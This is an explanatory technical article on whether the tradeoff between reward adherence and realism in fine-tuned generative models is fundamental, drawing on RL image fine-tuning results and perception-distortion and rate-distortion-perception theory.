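# Is the tradeoff between following instructions and producing natural output fundamental?

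## What would it mean for the tradeoff to be fundamental?

A generative model is a program that produces images, speech or text, usually in answer to a written instruction called a prompt. Developers tend to build one in two stages. They first train it to imitate a very large collection of photographs, recordings or human writing, which gives them a base model. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower goal, such as following instructions or earning high marks from an automatic scorer. Fine-tuning usually raises the marks, but it often makes the output less natural. Many researchers treat this as a tradeoff, and some call it fundamental, which can mean at least three quite different things.

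### An image model and its scorer

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an openly available image model. The model generated a group of pictures for each prompt, a scorer graded them, and an update made the better-graded pictures more likely. The scorer came from GenEval, a benchmark with prompts such as "a photo of four giraffes", where an object detector checks whether the right objects appear in the right number, colour and position. The GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95, but on a separate set of general prompts, the average grade from DeQA, a network that rates image quality, fell from 4.07 to 2.77.

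Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, later examined the released model and found the same pale background in every image. Compositions barely changed with the random seed, which sets the noise from which the model starts a picture. Other scorers lead to other defects. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, trained against HPSv2, a reward model (a network trained to score outputs in place of human judges). The scores kept climbing while the images became oversaturated. Training against a different reward model, UnifiedReward, made the images unnaturally dark.

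Liu and colleagues also ran the GenEval training with a penalty on drift, the distance between the fine-tuned model's output distribution and the base model's. The GenEval score again reached 0.95, but DeQA fell by only 0.06 points, to 4.01, compared with a drop of 1.30 without the penalty. Training took longer, but the model could learn to match prompts without most of the loss in DeQA.

Training still narrows the range of pictures somewhat, even with the penalty. Zhang and Liu measured how much the pictures for a single prompt differ from each other, and this diversity fell from 0.36 to 0.24 after training. Part of the fall is harmless, because pictures can be wrong in many ways, while correct ones resemble each other more. DeQA doesn't measure this change because it grades pictures one at a time. A claim about limits needs a definition of naturalness that also covers the diversity of pictures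 for the same prompt.

### Adherence as an average score

For a given prompt $x$, a generative model has no single fixed answer. It is a probability distribution $q(y \mid x)$ over possible outputs $y$, and each run draws one at random. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, describe language models in these terms, and a reward model as a function $r(x,y)$ that assigns a number to each pair of prompt and response. Adherence is the average reward, taken over prompts and over the outputs the model draws for them:

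$$A(q) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

This makes adherence depend on the scorer. Zhang and Liu give the example of the prompt "a purple bear". The base model drew a purple toy, which GenEval's detector labeled "teddy bear", so every attempt failed, though many people would accept the picture. After training without the drift penalty, the model drew a purple animal and passed every time. It is debatable whether the model had become any better at following the instruction.

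### Realism as a distance between distributions

A picture's probability under the natural distribution (the distribution of real images, recordings or human texts that serves as the reference) is a poor measure of its realism. *What makes an image realistic?* (2024) points out that natural image distributions generally assign high probability to flat, featureless images. Grading pictures one at a time also misses sameness across them. If a model produces only genuine photographs but draws them all from a fixed tenth of the natural distribution, no single picture will show that the rest of the distribution is missing.

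*The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017), a study of image restoration, therefore defines realism as the distance between the distribution of natural images, $p$, and the distribution of the algorithm's outputs, $q$. A smaller distance means more realism. The paper leaves the choice of distance open, and three choices matter most here.

Total variation (TV) is the largest disagreement between the two distributions about the probability of any event $A$. It runs from 0 to 1.

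$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \max_{A}\,|p(A) - q(A)|$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of $q$ from $p$ is the average evidence that a draw from $q$ gives that it came from $q$ rather than $p$. It is not symmetric, and it is infinite if $q$ produces things that never occur under $p$.

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\right]$$

The Wasserstein-2 distance treats the distributions as two piles of sand and measures the smallest root-mean-square distance the grains must move to turn one pile into the other. The minimum is over all ways $\pi$ of pairing natural outputs $y$ with generated outputs $y'$. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (Chen and Khisti, 2026) uses the square of this distance as its main measure of realism in compression.

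$$W_2(p,q) = \left(\min_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,\|y - y'\|^2\right)^{1/2}$$

These distances can differ so much that a limit may be severe under one and negligible under another. For the model that produces only a tenth of all photographs, TV is 0.9 and the KL divergence is $\ln 10$, about 2.3, while the Wasserstein distance depends on how far the missing photographs lie from the ones it keeps. Another model might reproduce every photograph in its natural proportion but shift each by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in pixel space. Its Wasserstein distance is at most $\varepsilon$, but if the shifted pictures never occur in nature, TV is 1 and the KL divergence is infinite.

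Total variation has the most direct meaning, because it fixes how well anyone could tell the model's output from the real thing. Show an observer one picture, which is natural with probability 1/2 and otherwise comes from the model. Any fixed strategy amounts to a set $A$ of pictures that the observer will call real. The observer is right with probability

$$\tfrac12\,p(A) + \tfrac12\,\bigl(1 - q(A)\bigr) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\bigl[p(A) - q(A)\bigr].$$

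The best strategy picks $A$ to make the bracket as large as possible, and its largest value is the total variation. Hence the best possible real-or-fake judge succeeds with probability

$$P_{\text{success}} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}(p,q).$$

When the two distributions are the same, the judge is right half the time. When the model only ever produces pictures from the same tenth of all photographs, the judge is right 95% of the time, even though every picture the judge sees is a real photograph.

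Human raters lack the best possible judge's exact knowledge of both distributions, so their success rate in such a test gives only a lower bound on the total variation. (Most experiments replace the judge with a measure such as FID, a distance computed from a neural network's image features.) A judge who saw a whole batch of pictures would do better than one who saw a single picture. *What makes an image realistic?* constructs a scoring rule for batches and shows that it recovers the KL divergence as the batch grows.

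### With or without the prompt

Blau and Michaeli's definition pools all outputs together. This is marginal realism: over all prompts combined, the outputs follow the distribution of natural ones. Conditional realism asks for more, namely that for each prompt the outputs follow the distribution of the natural outputs that go with that prompt. A small example separates them:

Suppose half of all prompts ask for a cat and half for a dog, and a model answers each cat prompt with a natural photograph of a dog and each dog prompt with one of a cat. The total variation distance between the model's images and natural photographs of the requested animals is 0 when pooled over prompts, but 1 for each prompt.

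In the cat-and-dog model, a judge can only guess from the pictures alone but is never wrong when also shown the prompts. This shows that perfect marginal realism does not imply perfect conditional realism, though *Conditional Perceptual Quality Preserving Image Compression* (2023) notes that the reverse implication holds. In that paper's example of handwritten digits, a marginal constraint allows any convincing digit, while a constraint conditional on the label "2" allows only convincing 2s. Chen and Khisti state that for compression in general, where the compressed file corresponds to the prompt, the conditional distance is never smaller than the marginal one.

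Whether a study finds a conflict at all may depend on whether it measures marginal or conditional realism. Blau and Michaeli observe that an algorithm can reach perfect marginal realism by ignoring its input and drawing natural images at random. Under marginal realism, then, only the adherence measure captures whether the output follows the prompt. Conditional realism already includes a good deal of instruction-following, since most natural pictures that people would caption "four giraffes" contain four giraffes.

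### Three claims behind one word

The strongest claim is that the task itself imposes the tradeoff, so that no generator could avoid it, even one built with perfect knowledge of the natural distribution and of the scorer. Blau and Michaeli proved a claim of this kind for image restoration, where some combinations of accuracy and realism are out of reach "regardless of the algorithmic scheme". Establishing such a limit requires a proof that covers every possible distribution of outputs, not just those of the networks people have trained. Failed attempts to beat the tradeoff can't replace that proof, because a single later success would refute the claim. The proof also has to apply to the task in question. In restoration, the output should match an original image, but no such original exists for "a photo of four giraffes". Even where a proof does apply, the conflict it establishes could be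 too small to notice.

A more modest claim is that no algorithm could do better with a given base model and reward. Much of the theory of fine-tuning is about this limit. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive the largest possible gain in reward for a given KL divergence from the base model, and call it a fundamental limit. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) defines the best model at a given KL divergence and notes that, by definition, no other technique can do better. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) proves that, in typical collections of text from an aligned model, average reward trades off linearly against average log-probability under the base model.

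These results are exact, but they measure distance from the base model, which is an imperfect copy of the natural distribution. On prompts about spatial relations, such as a cup to the left of an umbrella, Zhang and Liu found that only 16% of the base model's samples showed what the prompt asked for. Real photographs with such captions presumably match them far more often, so a model that moves away from its base on those prompts is probably moving closer to the natural distribution, at least in layout. The relevant evidence is a computed frontier, the curve of best achievable reward at each distance from the base, for one base model and one reward. One can test whether the limit comes from that pair or from the task by swapping in a better base model or a different reward and checking whether realism improves at the same level of adherence.

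The weakest claim is only that current methods do not overcome the tradeoff. *PromptRL* (2026) reports a "fundamental tension" between quality and diversity in modern image models, based on a set of measurements. The same paper finds that rewriting the prompts with a language model first restores some variety without lowering the quality scores. This finding is hard to reconcile with a strict limit, even for those models.

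Fine-tuning sometimes reduces a model's diversity with almost no gain in how well it follows prompts. *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports results for an earlier method, RAFT, on the image model Stable Diffusion 3. Diversity fell from 5.08 to 1.85, while the prompt-matching score rose from 29.27 to 29.35, well within the margin of error. In text, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that drawing several responses and keeping the highest-scoring one comes close to the frontier they computed, while two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fall well short of it.

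A comparison at equal adherence can expose a shortfall of current methods. If a second method reaches the same adherence score with better realism, the first method's extra loss of realism was due to that method. Liu and colleagues' two runs at a GenEval score of 0.95 allow this comparison. However, *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that runs with and without a KL penalty showed similar defects once they reached comparable rewards, so the penalty mainly changed how long the defects took to appear. That finding is qualitative, and timing is a difficult way to explain the gap of 1.24 DeQA points between Liu and colleagues' runs at the same GenEval score. Still, the Flow-GRPO figures come from one base model and one quality rater, and the penalty may well do less under other rewards.

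Wang and colleagues trace the oversaturated images to the way GRPO, the algorithm in their experiments, rescales scores. GRPO divides each picture's score by the spread of scores within its group. When the pictures in a group are nearly equal in quality, the spread is tiny, and trivial differences in score produce large updates. The researchers replaced the raw scores with win rates from pairwise comparisons, which are more spread out, and the oversaturation decreased substantially. To that extent, it came from the rescaling and not from a limit of the task, which would have remained after the change.

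## What has been proved about accuracy and realism in image restoration?

Image restoration means recovering a picture from a damaged copy, for instance by removing noise, sharpening a blurry photo or enlarging a small image. Blau and Michaeli proved their limit for this task.

The undamaged picture $X$ is a random draw from the natural distribution $p_X$. The damage turns it into an input $Y$, and a restoration method makes an estimate $\hat X$ from $Y$ alone. The method may add its own randomness, so one input can lead to different estimates, but $\hat X$ and $X$ are independent given $Y$. Distortion is the average error $\mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat X)]$, where $\Delta$ can be any error measure that is never negative and is zero for a perfect copy. The theory begins with marginal realism, measured by the distance between $p_X$ and the pooled distribution of estimates, $p_{\hat X}$.

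Accuracy and realism can conflict only when the damage destroys information, so that several originals could have produced the same input. The posterior distribution gives the probability of each possible original for a given input.

### Why the best guesses look unnatural

The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all possible originals, weighted by their probability given the degraded image. Suppose noise makes it unclear whether an edge in a photograph lies a little to the left or a little to the right. Both possible originals have a sharp edge, but this estimate averages them, so its edge is blurred.

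Blau and Michaeli show the same effect with a "picture" of a single number. $X$ is $-1$, $0$ or $1$, with probabilities $p_1$, $p_0$ and $p_1$, and the input is $Y = X + N$, where $N$ is Gaussian noise with variance 1. If the three values are equally likely and the input is 0.5, the posterior probabilities of $-1$, $0$ and $1$ are about 0.16, 0.42 and 0.42. The least-squares estimate is then 0.27, a value that $X$ never takes. Over all inputs, the estimates fill the interval between $-1$ and $1$, so a judge who knows the three possible values can recognise practically every estimate as fake.

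A method can avoid averaging by choosing the most probable original, which is the best choice when all wrong answers count as equally bad. Its outputs are always possible originals, but they can still have the wrong distribution. In the example, the value 1 is more probable than 0 when

$$\log p_1 - \tfrac12 (y-1)^2 > \log p_0 - \tfrac12 y^2, \quad\text{that is,}\quad y > \tfrac12 - \log\frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

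If $\log(p_1/p_0)$ exceeds $1/2$, 1 beats 0 for every positive input and, by symmetry, $-1$ beats 0 for every negative one, so the method never outputs 0. For example, when $p_1 = 0.4$ and $p_0 = 0.2$, none of the estimates are 0, even though a fifth of the originals are.

Blau and Michaeli saw both failures when they removed noise from images of handwritten digits. Their collection held 54,000 digit images and 5,400 blank ones. The least-squares estimates were blurred, while the most probable estimates were blank more often as the noise grew. Because all the blanks are identical, a blank is 5,400 times as probable as any particular digit image before the noisy input is considered. The noisier the input, the harder it is for evidence of a digit to outweigh that advantage.

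### Other error measures

Researchers have often blamed unnatural restorations on squared error and looked for measures closer to human judgement. Ideally, the method with the lowest average error would also have $p_{\hat X} = p_X$. An error measure with this property is called distribution preserving, and such measures exist for particular problems. If $p_0 = 0$ in the example above, $X$ is $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability, and outputting the most probable value gives exactly the right distribution. But if 1 occurs 60% of the time instead of 50%, the method outputs it 61.6% of the time, so the distributions no longer match.

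An error measure is *stably* distribution preserving if minimizing its average still gives restored images the same distribution as the originals after every small change in the joint distribution of originals and inputs. Blau and Michaeli prove that no measure has this property if the damage is non-invertible and a single restoration method has the lowest average error (Theorem 1).

The proof starts from the fact that the best output for each input depends on the posterior for that input and not on how common the input is. If some inputs become more common and others rarer, without any posterior changing, the best method stays the same, but $p_X$ and $p_{\hat X}$ both shift. They can match after every such shift only if the method uses posterior sampling, which means drawing an output at random from the natural outputs consistent with the input. But posterior sampling can give many different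 outputs for the same input, so it has the lowest error only if all these outputs tie for the lowest expected error. A method that used only some of them would then do equally well, which contradicts the assumption that only one method is best.

Theorem 2 covers the case where several methods tie for the lowest possible error. This can happen when the error measure compares features that a neural network computes from the images, because different images may have the same features. At least one of the tied methods must then have the wrong distribution, because we can split the tied outputs into two groups and build one method that avoids the first group and another that avoids the second. Both have the lowest possible error, but their pooled distributions differ, so they can't both equal $p_X$.

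These two theorems are weaker than they may sound. Theorem 1 allows a measure to work perfectly on the task at hand, as long as it fails on some slightly different task. Theorem 2 allows one of the tied methods to be perfectly realistic. But they do show that minimising an error measure, however well chosen, doesn't guarantee realism.

How much accuracy does realism cost, then? The distortion-perception function gives the lowest distortion any method can reach while its outputs stay within a distance $P$ of the natural distribution:

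$$D(P) = \min_{p_{\hat X|Y}} \left\{\, \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat X)] \;:\; d(p_X, p_{\hat X}) \le P \,\right\}$$

Blau and Michaeli study the same curve with the axes swapped, as the best realism at each level of distortion. They prove in Theorem 3 that the curve never rises and that it is convex if the distance is convex. It can't rise because a larger $P$ only adds methods to choose from. To see why it is convex, take two optimal methods and toss a biased coin to decide which one to use on each input. The distortion of this mixture is the weighted average of the two distortions. For a convex distance, such as total variation or the KL divergence, the mixture's distance from $p_X$ is at most the weighted average of the two distances. The curve therefore never lies above the straight line between two of its points, and each equal step toward the natural distribution adds at least as much distortion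 as the one before.

The theorem holds for any error measure, but a curve that never rises can still be flat. It is flat in the case $p_0 = 0$ above, where the most accurate method is already perfectly realistic. The general theorems therefore allow for tasks with no tradeoff, and they do not establish how large the tradeoff is in other tasks.

### The exact curve for squared error

Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, derived the whole tradeoff curve for squared error and the Wasserstein-2 distance. The curve depends on only two numbers, the squared error $D^*$ of the least-squares estimate $X^*$ and the distance $P^* = W_2(p_X, p_{X^*})$ between the natural distribution and that estimate's distribution.

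$$D(P) = D^* + \bigl[(P^* - P)_+\bigr]^2$$

The plus sign means that negative values count as zero. The result assumes nothing about the images or the damage except finite means and variances.

The first step in the derivation is to split the error of an arbitrary method into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\|X - \hat X\|^2 = D^* + \mathbb{E}\|X^* - \hat X\|^2$$

The cross term is zero because the error of $X^*$ averages to zero for every input, and $\hat X$ contains no information about the original beyond that input. Every method's error therefore includes $D^*$, and the rest depends only on how far its outputs are from the least-squares estimate. Because the Wasserstein-2 distance uses the best possible pairing of outputs with estimates, this extra error is at least $W_2^2(p_{X^*}, p_{\hat X})$.

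The triangle inequality then limits how small that distance can be. If the method's outputs are within $P$ of the natural distribution,

$$P^* = W_2(p_X, p_{X^*}) \le W_2(p_X, p_{\hat X}) + W_2(p_{\hat X}, p_{X^*}) \le P + W_2(p_{\hat X}, p_{X^*}).$$

The distribution of the outputs is therefore at least $P^* - P$ away from the distribution of $X^*$, and every method has a squared error of at least $D^* + [(P^*-P)_+]^2$.

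To show that some method reaches this bound, start at $P = 0$. Think of the distribution of $X^*$ as a pile of sand and move it onto $p_X$ with as little movement as possible. This turns each least-squares estimate into a new estimate $\hat X_0$, which has the natural distribution and lies a root-mean-square distance $P^*$ from $X^*$. For any other $P$ up to $P^*$, Freirich and colleagues average the two pixel by pixel, with a weight of $w = P/P^*$ on the least-squares estimate:

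$$\hat X_P = w\,X^* + (1-w)\,\hat X_0$$

This estimate is at distance $P$ from $\hat X_0$ and $P^* - P$ from $X^*$, so it meets the realism constraint with the lowest possible error. It is optimal because its distribution lies on the shortest path between those of $\hat X_0$ and $X^*$.

The curve is quadratic, so the first gains in realism add little error. Closing half the distance between the least-squares estimate and the natural distribution adds only a quarter as much error as closing all of it.

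Posterior sampling also produces outputs with the natural distribution, but its squared error is $2D^*$. For a given input, the original and the sample are independent draws from the same posterior, so their variances around the posterior mean add. Each variance averages $D^*$ over all inputs. Blau and Michaeli conclude that perfect realism is always achievable with at most twice the minimum squared error. Doubling the squared error lowers the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic accuracy scale common in this field, by 3 decibels.

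The closed form shows that perfect realism usually requires an error below $2D^*$. Since $P^*$ is the root-mean-square distance between $X$ and $X^*$ under the best pairing, it can't exceed their distance in the actual pairing, which is $\sqrt{D^*}$. The minimum error under perfect realism is therefore $D^* + (P^*)^2 \le 2D^*$. Freirich and colleagues find that the two sides are equal, for instance, when the input reveals some components of the picture exactly and nothing about the rest, which they consider unlikely in practice. Most real inputs carry partial information about many components, and posterior sampling then adds more error than marginal realism requires.

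### A worked example

Let $X$ be a single number from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the noise also have variance 1. The least-squares estimate is $X^* = Y/2$. Its squared error is $D^* = 0.5$, and its outputs are Gaussian with variance 0.5, too narrow a spread for the originals. The Wasserstein-2 distance between two Gaussians with the same mean is the difference between their standard deviations, so

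$$P^* = 1 - \sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.293, \qquad D(0) = 0.5 + 0.293^2 \approx 0.586.$$

Scaling up the least-squares estimate until its variance is 1 gives $\hat X_0 = Y/\sqrt2$, which has perfect marginal realism. Its squared error is 17% higher than that of the least-squares estimate, while posterior sampling's is 100% higher, at 1.0.

Accepting a 17% increase in error can make restorations much harder for a judge to tell from originals. Given a single number, the best judge can tell a least-squares estimate from an original 58% of the time, barely better than guessing. Given a hundred independent numbers of this kind, the judge is right more than 99% of the time, but perfect realism still increases the error by 17%.

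However, the stretched estimate has a serious weakness: it always returns the same number for a given input, even though the possible originals have a standard deviation of 0.707 around $Y/2$. Its outputs look natural only when pooled over inputs. The last column of the table gives the root-mean-square distance between the method's outputs for each input and the originals for that input.

| Estimate | Formula | Squared error | Distance, pooled | Distance, input by input |
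|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | $Y/2$ | 0.5 | 0.293 | 0.707 |
| Stretched | $Y/\sqrt2$ | 0.586 | 0 | 0.765 |
| Posterior sample | $Y/2$ plus noise of variance 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Stretching makes marginal realism perfect but conditional realism slightly worse than before.

### The cost of conditional realism

Under perfect conditional realism, the estimates for each input follow the posterior for that input. That is the definition of posterior sampling, so the squared error is exactly $2D^*$, and no cleverer method can reduce it. Wang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Traversing Distortion-Perception Tradeoff using a Single Score-Based Generative Model*, derived the rest of the curve for a fixed input $y$ with a Gaussian posterior. If $V$ is the total variance of that posterior, then for $P \le \sqrt V$

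$$D(P) = V + \bigl(\sqrt V - P\bigr)^2.$$

This has the same form as the marginal curve. For a fixed input, the least-squares estimate is a single point, and its distance from the posterior is $\sqrt V$, the largest possible value.

The researchers also proposed a method that follows this curve. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps, adding a little fresh noise at each step. When the steps also use the damaged input, the result is approximately a posterior sample. The researchers multiplied the variance of the fresh noise by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$ the model samples from the posterior, and at $\lambda = 0$ it gives the least-squares estimate. They proved that the values in between are optimal when the posterior is Gaussian.

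Posterior sampling's higher error may be worth accepting even if marginal realism is the goal. Some damage, such as shrinking an image, involves no randomness. A restoration should then be consistent, meaning that applying the same damage to it gives back the input. *Reasons for the Superiority of Stochastic Estimators over Deterministic Ones* (2022) proves that only posterior sampling combines perfect consistency with perfect marginal realism. If restored images have the same distribution as originals, and the damage turns both into the same inputs, then restored images and inputs have the same joint distribution as originals and inputs, as in posterior sampling. A method with perfect marginal realism and an error below $2D^*$ must therefore sometimes produce a picture that contradicts its input.

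A method without randomness can't meet both conditions, because it gives only one output for each input, even when several originals are possible. *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration* (2023) shows that such a method becomes extremely sensitive to its input as it comes close to meeting both. Its outputs have to vary as much as the possible originals do, and only tiny differences between inputs can produce that variation.

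### Realism and uncertainty

A sharp restoration can contain convincing details that were not in the original. Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, call these hallucinations and relate them to the uncertainty of the restoration error. They measure uncertainty by entropy power, which for a random quantity $Z$ with $d$ dimensions and entropy $h(Z)$ is

$$N(Z) = \frac{1}{2\pi e}\, e^{2h(Z)/d}.$$

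For Gaussian noise that is independent and equally strong in every dimension, entropy power is the variance. The inherent uncertainty of a restoration task is the entropy power of the original given the input, $N(X \mid Y)$. The uncertainty of a method is the entropy power of its error given the input, $N(\hat X - X \mid Y)$. A method's uncertainty can't be lower than the inherent uncertainty, because its output $\hat X$ adds no information about $X$ beyond what the input contains.

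Cohen and colleagues prove that perfect realism requires at least twice the inherent uncertainty, and exactly twice if the distributions are Gaussian. They use conditional realism, so the estimate and the original are independent draws from the same posterior, and the error is the difference between them. By the entropy power inequality, the entropy power of a sum of independent quantities is at least the sum of their entropy powers. The same is true of a difference, which gives the factor of two.

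The doubling depends on the conditional definition of realism. In the Gaussian example, the inherent uncertainty is 0.5, and posterior sampling doubles it to 1.0. The stretched estimate $Y/\sqrt2$ has perfect marginal realism, but its uncertainty is still 0.5 because it adds no randomness for a given input.

For imperfect realism, Cohen and colleagues use the Rényi divergence of order 1/2, a relative of the KL divergence, averaged over inputs. At a divergence of $P$, the uncertainty is at least $\eta(P)$ times the inherent uncertainty, where

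$$\eta(P) = 2e^{2P/d} - \sqrt{\bigl(2e^{2P/d} - 1\bigr)^2 - 1}.$$

This factor falls from 2 at $P = 0$ toward 1 as $P$ grows. Because $P$ appears only as $P/d$, the factor falls very slowly for images, which have many dimensions. For example, suppose a judge sees both the damaged input and a picture that is either the original or a restoration. If the image has 100,000 colour values and the best possible judge errs just 1% of the time on every input, $P$ is at most about 7.8 and $\eta$ is still above 1.97. A method that fools this judge even occasionally therefore has almost the full doubling of uncertainty. The tradeoff is close to all or nothing when realism is measured by the judge's success, but gradual when it is measured by Wasserstein distance.

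The researchers also compared existing methods for enlarging images and filling in missing regions, and none combined low uncertainty with high realism. Because entropy is hard to estimate for whole images, they plotted a Gaussian upper bound instead, so the experiments illustrate the theorem more than they test it.

### Moving along the curve with one model

Blau and Michaeli compared 16 algorithms that enlarge images fourfold. No algorithm was among both the most accurate and the most realistic on any of the six error measures. The most realistic algorithms had nearly $\sqrt2$ times the root-mean-square error of the most accurate ones, which is close to the factor of two in squared error for posterior sampling.

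Part of that gap was avoidable. Freirich and colleagues averaged the outputs of two existing algorithms, the accurate EDSR and the realistic ESRGAN, pixel by pixel with different weights, as their theorem recommends. The averages came closer to the estimated optimal curve than the individual algorithms in the comparison. One average had nearly the same root-mean-square error as a version of SRGAN, another algorithm (18.15 against 18.09), but was more realistic, so SRGAN had not reached the limit. The measure of realism was rather coarse, though, since it compared only the means and covariances of small image patches.

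More recent methods move along the curve with a single model. *Flow Map Denoisers* (Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra, 2026) uses a flow map, a generative model that learns to jump between noise levels instead of removing noise in many small steps. A setting called the lookahead determines how far the model jumps. With the shortest lookahead, the model gives the least-squares estimate. With the longest, it maps the noisy image to the natural distribution without adding randomness. In the Gaussian example, increasing the lookahead raises the factor that multiplies $Y$ from 0.5 to 0.707. The paper proves that every setting is optimal for Gaussian signals with equal variance in all directions.

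For photographs, Zilberstein and colleagues have only experimental evidence. They built the flow map into an iterative restoration algorithm and tested it on animal faces with 90% of the pixels missing. Going from the shortest to the longest lookahead lowered the FID from 13.49 to 9.11 (better realism) and the PSNR from 24.99 to 23.23 decibels. That is about 1.5 times the squared error, less than the factor of two for exact posterior sampling. But the baseline is the model's own most accurate setting, which may not reach the true minimum error. They also point out that their method targets marginal realism, whereas methods that adjust the random noise for each input target conditional realism. Two methods on the same plot of distortion against FID can therefore be approaching different limits.

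The method in *Stage-wise Distortion-Perception Traversal in Zero-shot Inverse Problems with Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the most probable original, adds noise to it, and then removes the noise by approximate posterior sampling. The more noise it adds, the closer the result should come to a posterior sample. It uses the most probable original in place of the least-squares estimate, which would require averaging many samples. This substitution can fail badly, as the digit example shows, so the theory behind the method assumes that the posterior has a single, sharp peak. On all four restoration tasks with face images, the method gave better combinations of error and FID than the earlier methods it was compared with.

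On everyday photographs with less noise, the results were mixed. When Zhang and colleagues enlarged images fourfold, sampling improved the FID from 107.57 to 87.20 and lowered the PSNR from 25.03 to 24.49, as the theory predicts. When they filled in missing pixels, sampling made both worse. The PSNR fell from 28.14 to 27.22, and the FID rose from 61.35 to 92.23. They explain that less noise leaves fewer plausible originals, which brings accuracy and realism into closer agreement. That may explain why sampling could improve realism only slightly, but not why it reduced realism so much. An exact posterior sampler would match the natural distribution perfectly, so the loss must come from the approximate sampler, the pretrained model or the noise in an FID computed from only 100 images.

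## How does the amount of information in the input change the limit?

A restoration method has to work with whatever survives the damage, whereas in lossy compression a sender chooses what to keep. The sender encodes the original $X$ as a short message, and a receiver turns the message into a reconstruction $\hat X$. The rate is the length of the message in bits. Yang and Mandt (2026), in *Advances in Diffusion-Based Generative Compression*, point out that the receiver's task is a restoration problem, with the message in place of the damaged picture. A longer message leaves fewer possible originals, so a higher rate should weaken the conflict between accuracy and realism.

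### The rate-distortion-perception function

Blau and Michaeli (2019), in *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, added a limit on the rate to their earlier tradeoff. The rate-distortion-perception function is the lowest distortion possible at a rate of $R$ bits and within a distance $P$ of the natural distribution:

$$D(R,P) = \min_{p_{\hat X|X}} \left\{\, \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat X)] \;:\; I(X;\hat X) \le R,\;\; d(p_X,p_{\hat X}) \le P \,\right\}$$

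The mutual information $I(X;\hat X)$ is the average number of bits the reconstruction gives about the original. It is zero if the two are independent, and it can't exceed the length of the message. Without the realism condition, the formula is Shannon's distortion-rate function, $D(R)$.

Blau and Michaeli proved that allowing a higher bit rate or less realism never raises the minimum distortion, and that this minimum is a convex function of the two. When distortion is measured as squared error, requiring perfect realism at most doubles the minimum at any given bit rate. They found that the conflict between low distortion and realism is strongest at low bit rates.

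The formula alone doesn't guarantee that a real sender and receiver can reach this minimum. Theis and Wagner first proved that they can, for a sender who compresses a long sequence of independent symbols at $R$ bits per symbol. Their scheme needed an unlimited supply of random bits known to both sides. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Rate-Distortion-Perception Function*, showed that the shared bits are unnecessary, and that no added randomness is needed at all if realism may be slightly imperfect. This works because the original sequence is itself random, and a well-designed code can spread that randomness over the output so that every symbol has nearly the right distribution.

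These proofs require realism only for each symbol separately, which is a weak condition. Suppose natural sequences are independent fair coin flips. A code that outputs all heads half the time and all tails the other half has the right distribution at every position, but anyone would recognise its sequences as fake. Sequence-level realism requires the whole sequence to have the natural distribution, which can be much harder to achieve.

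### The price in a Gaussian example

*Universal Rate-Distortion-Perception Representations for Lossy Compression* (2021) derived a closed form for a Gaussian source with squared error and the squared Wasserstein-2 distance. If $P$ stands for the distance itself, as in the restoration formula, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the source, then

$$D(R,P) = \sigma^2 2^{-2R} + \left[\left(\sigma - \sigma\sqrt{1-2^{-2R}} - P\right)_+\right]^2.$$

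This has the same structure as the curve of Freirich and colleagues. The first term is the lowest possible error, which each additional bit cuts to a quarter of its previous value. The most accurate reconstruction has a standard deviation of only $\sigma\sqrt{1-2^{-2R}}$, and the bracket contains the difference between $\sigma$ and that value, minus the distance $P$ permits.

The table gives the squared error for variance 1. The last column follows from a theorem for sequence-level realism when the two sides share no random bits.

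| Bits per number | No realism required | Perfect realism, each symbol | Perfect realism, whole sequence, no shared randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.586 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.268 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.0625 | 0.0635 | 0.125 |

With zero bits, the receiver has no information about the original. The most accurate output is the mean, 0, with an error of 1. A realistic output has to be an independent random draw, which doubles the error. With one bit, symbol-level realism raises the error 7% above the minimum achievable at that rate. With two bits the increase is 1.6%, and each further bit cuts it to roughly a quarter. For whole sequences without shared randomness, realism doubles the minimum error at every rate, although the extra error still shrinks in absolute terms with each bit.

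Chen and Khisti report that the Gaussian source is the worst case for the symbol-level function. Any other source with the same variance can reach every combination of rate, accuracy and realism that the Gaussian can, so the third column is an upper limit on what symbol-level realism requires.

Requiring realism also changes what the message should contain. For a signal with several independent Gaussian components, the most accurate code at a low rate assigns no bits to the weak ones, which in pictures are often the fine detail. Chen and Khisti note that when a realism constraint is active, every component receives some bits.

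### Shared and private randomness

A receiver's random choices are private if only the receiver knows their outcome. Shared randomness (or common randomness) consists of random bits that the sender and receiver both know in advance. These bits contain no information about the original and don't count toward the message.

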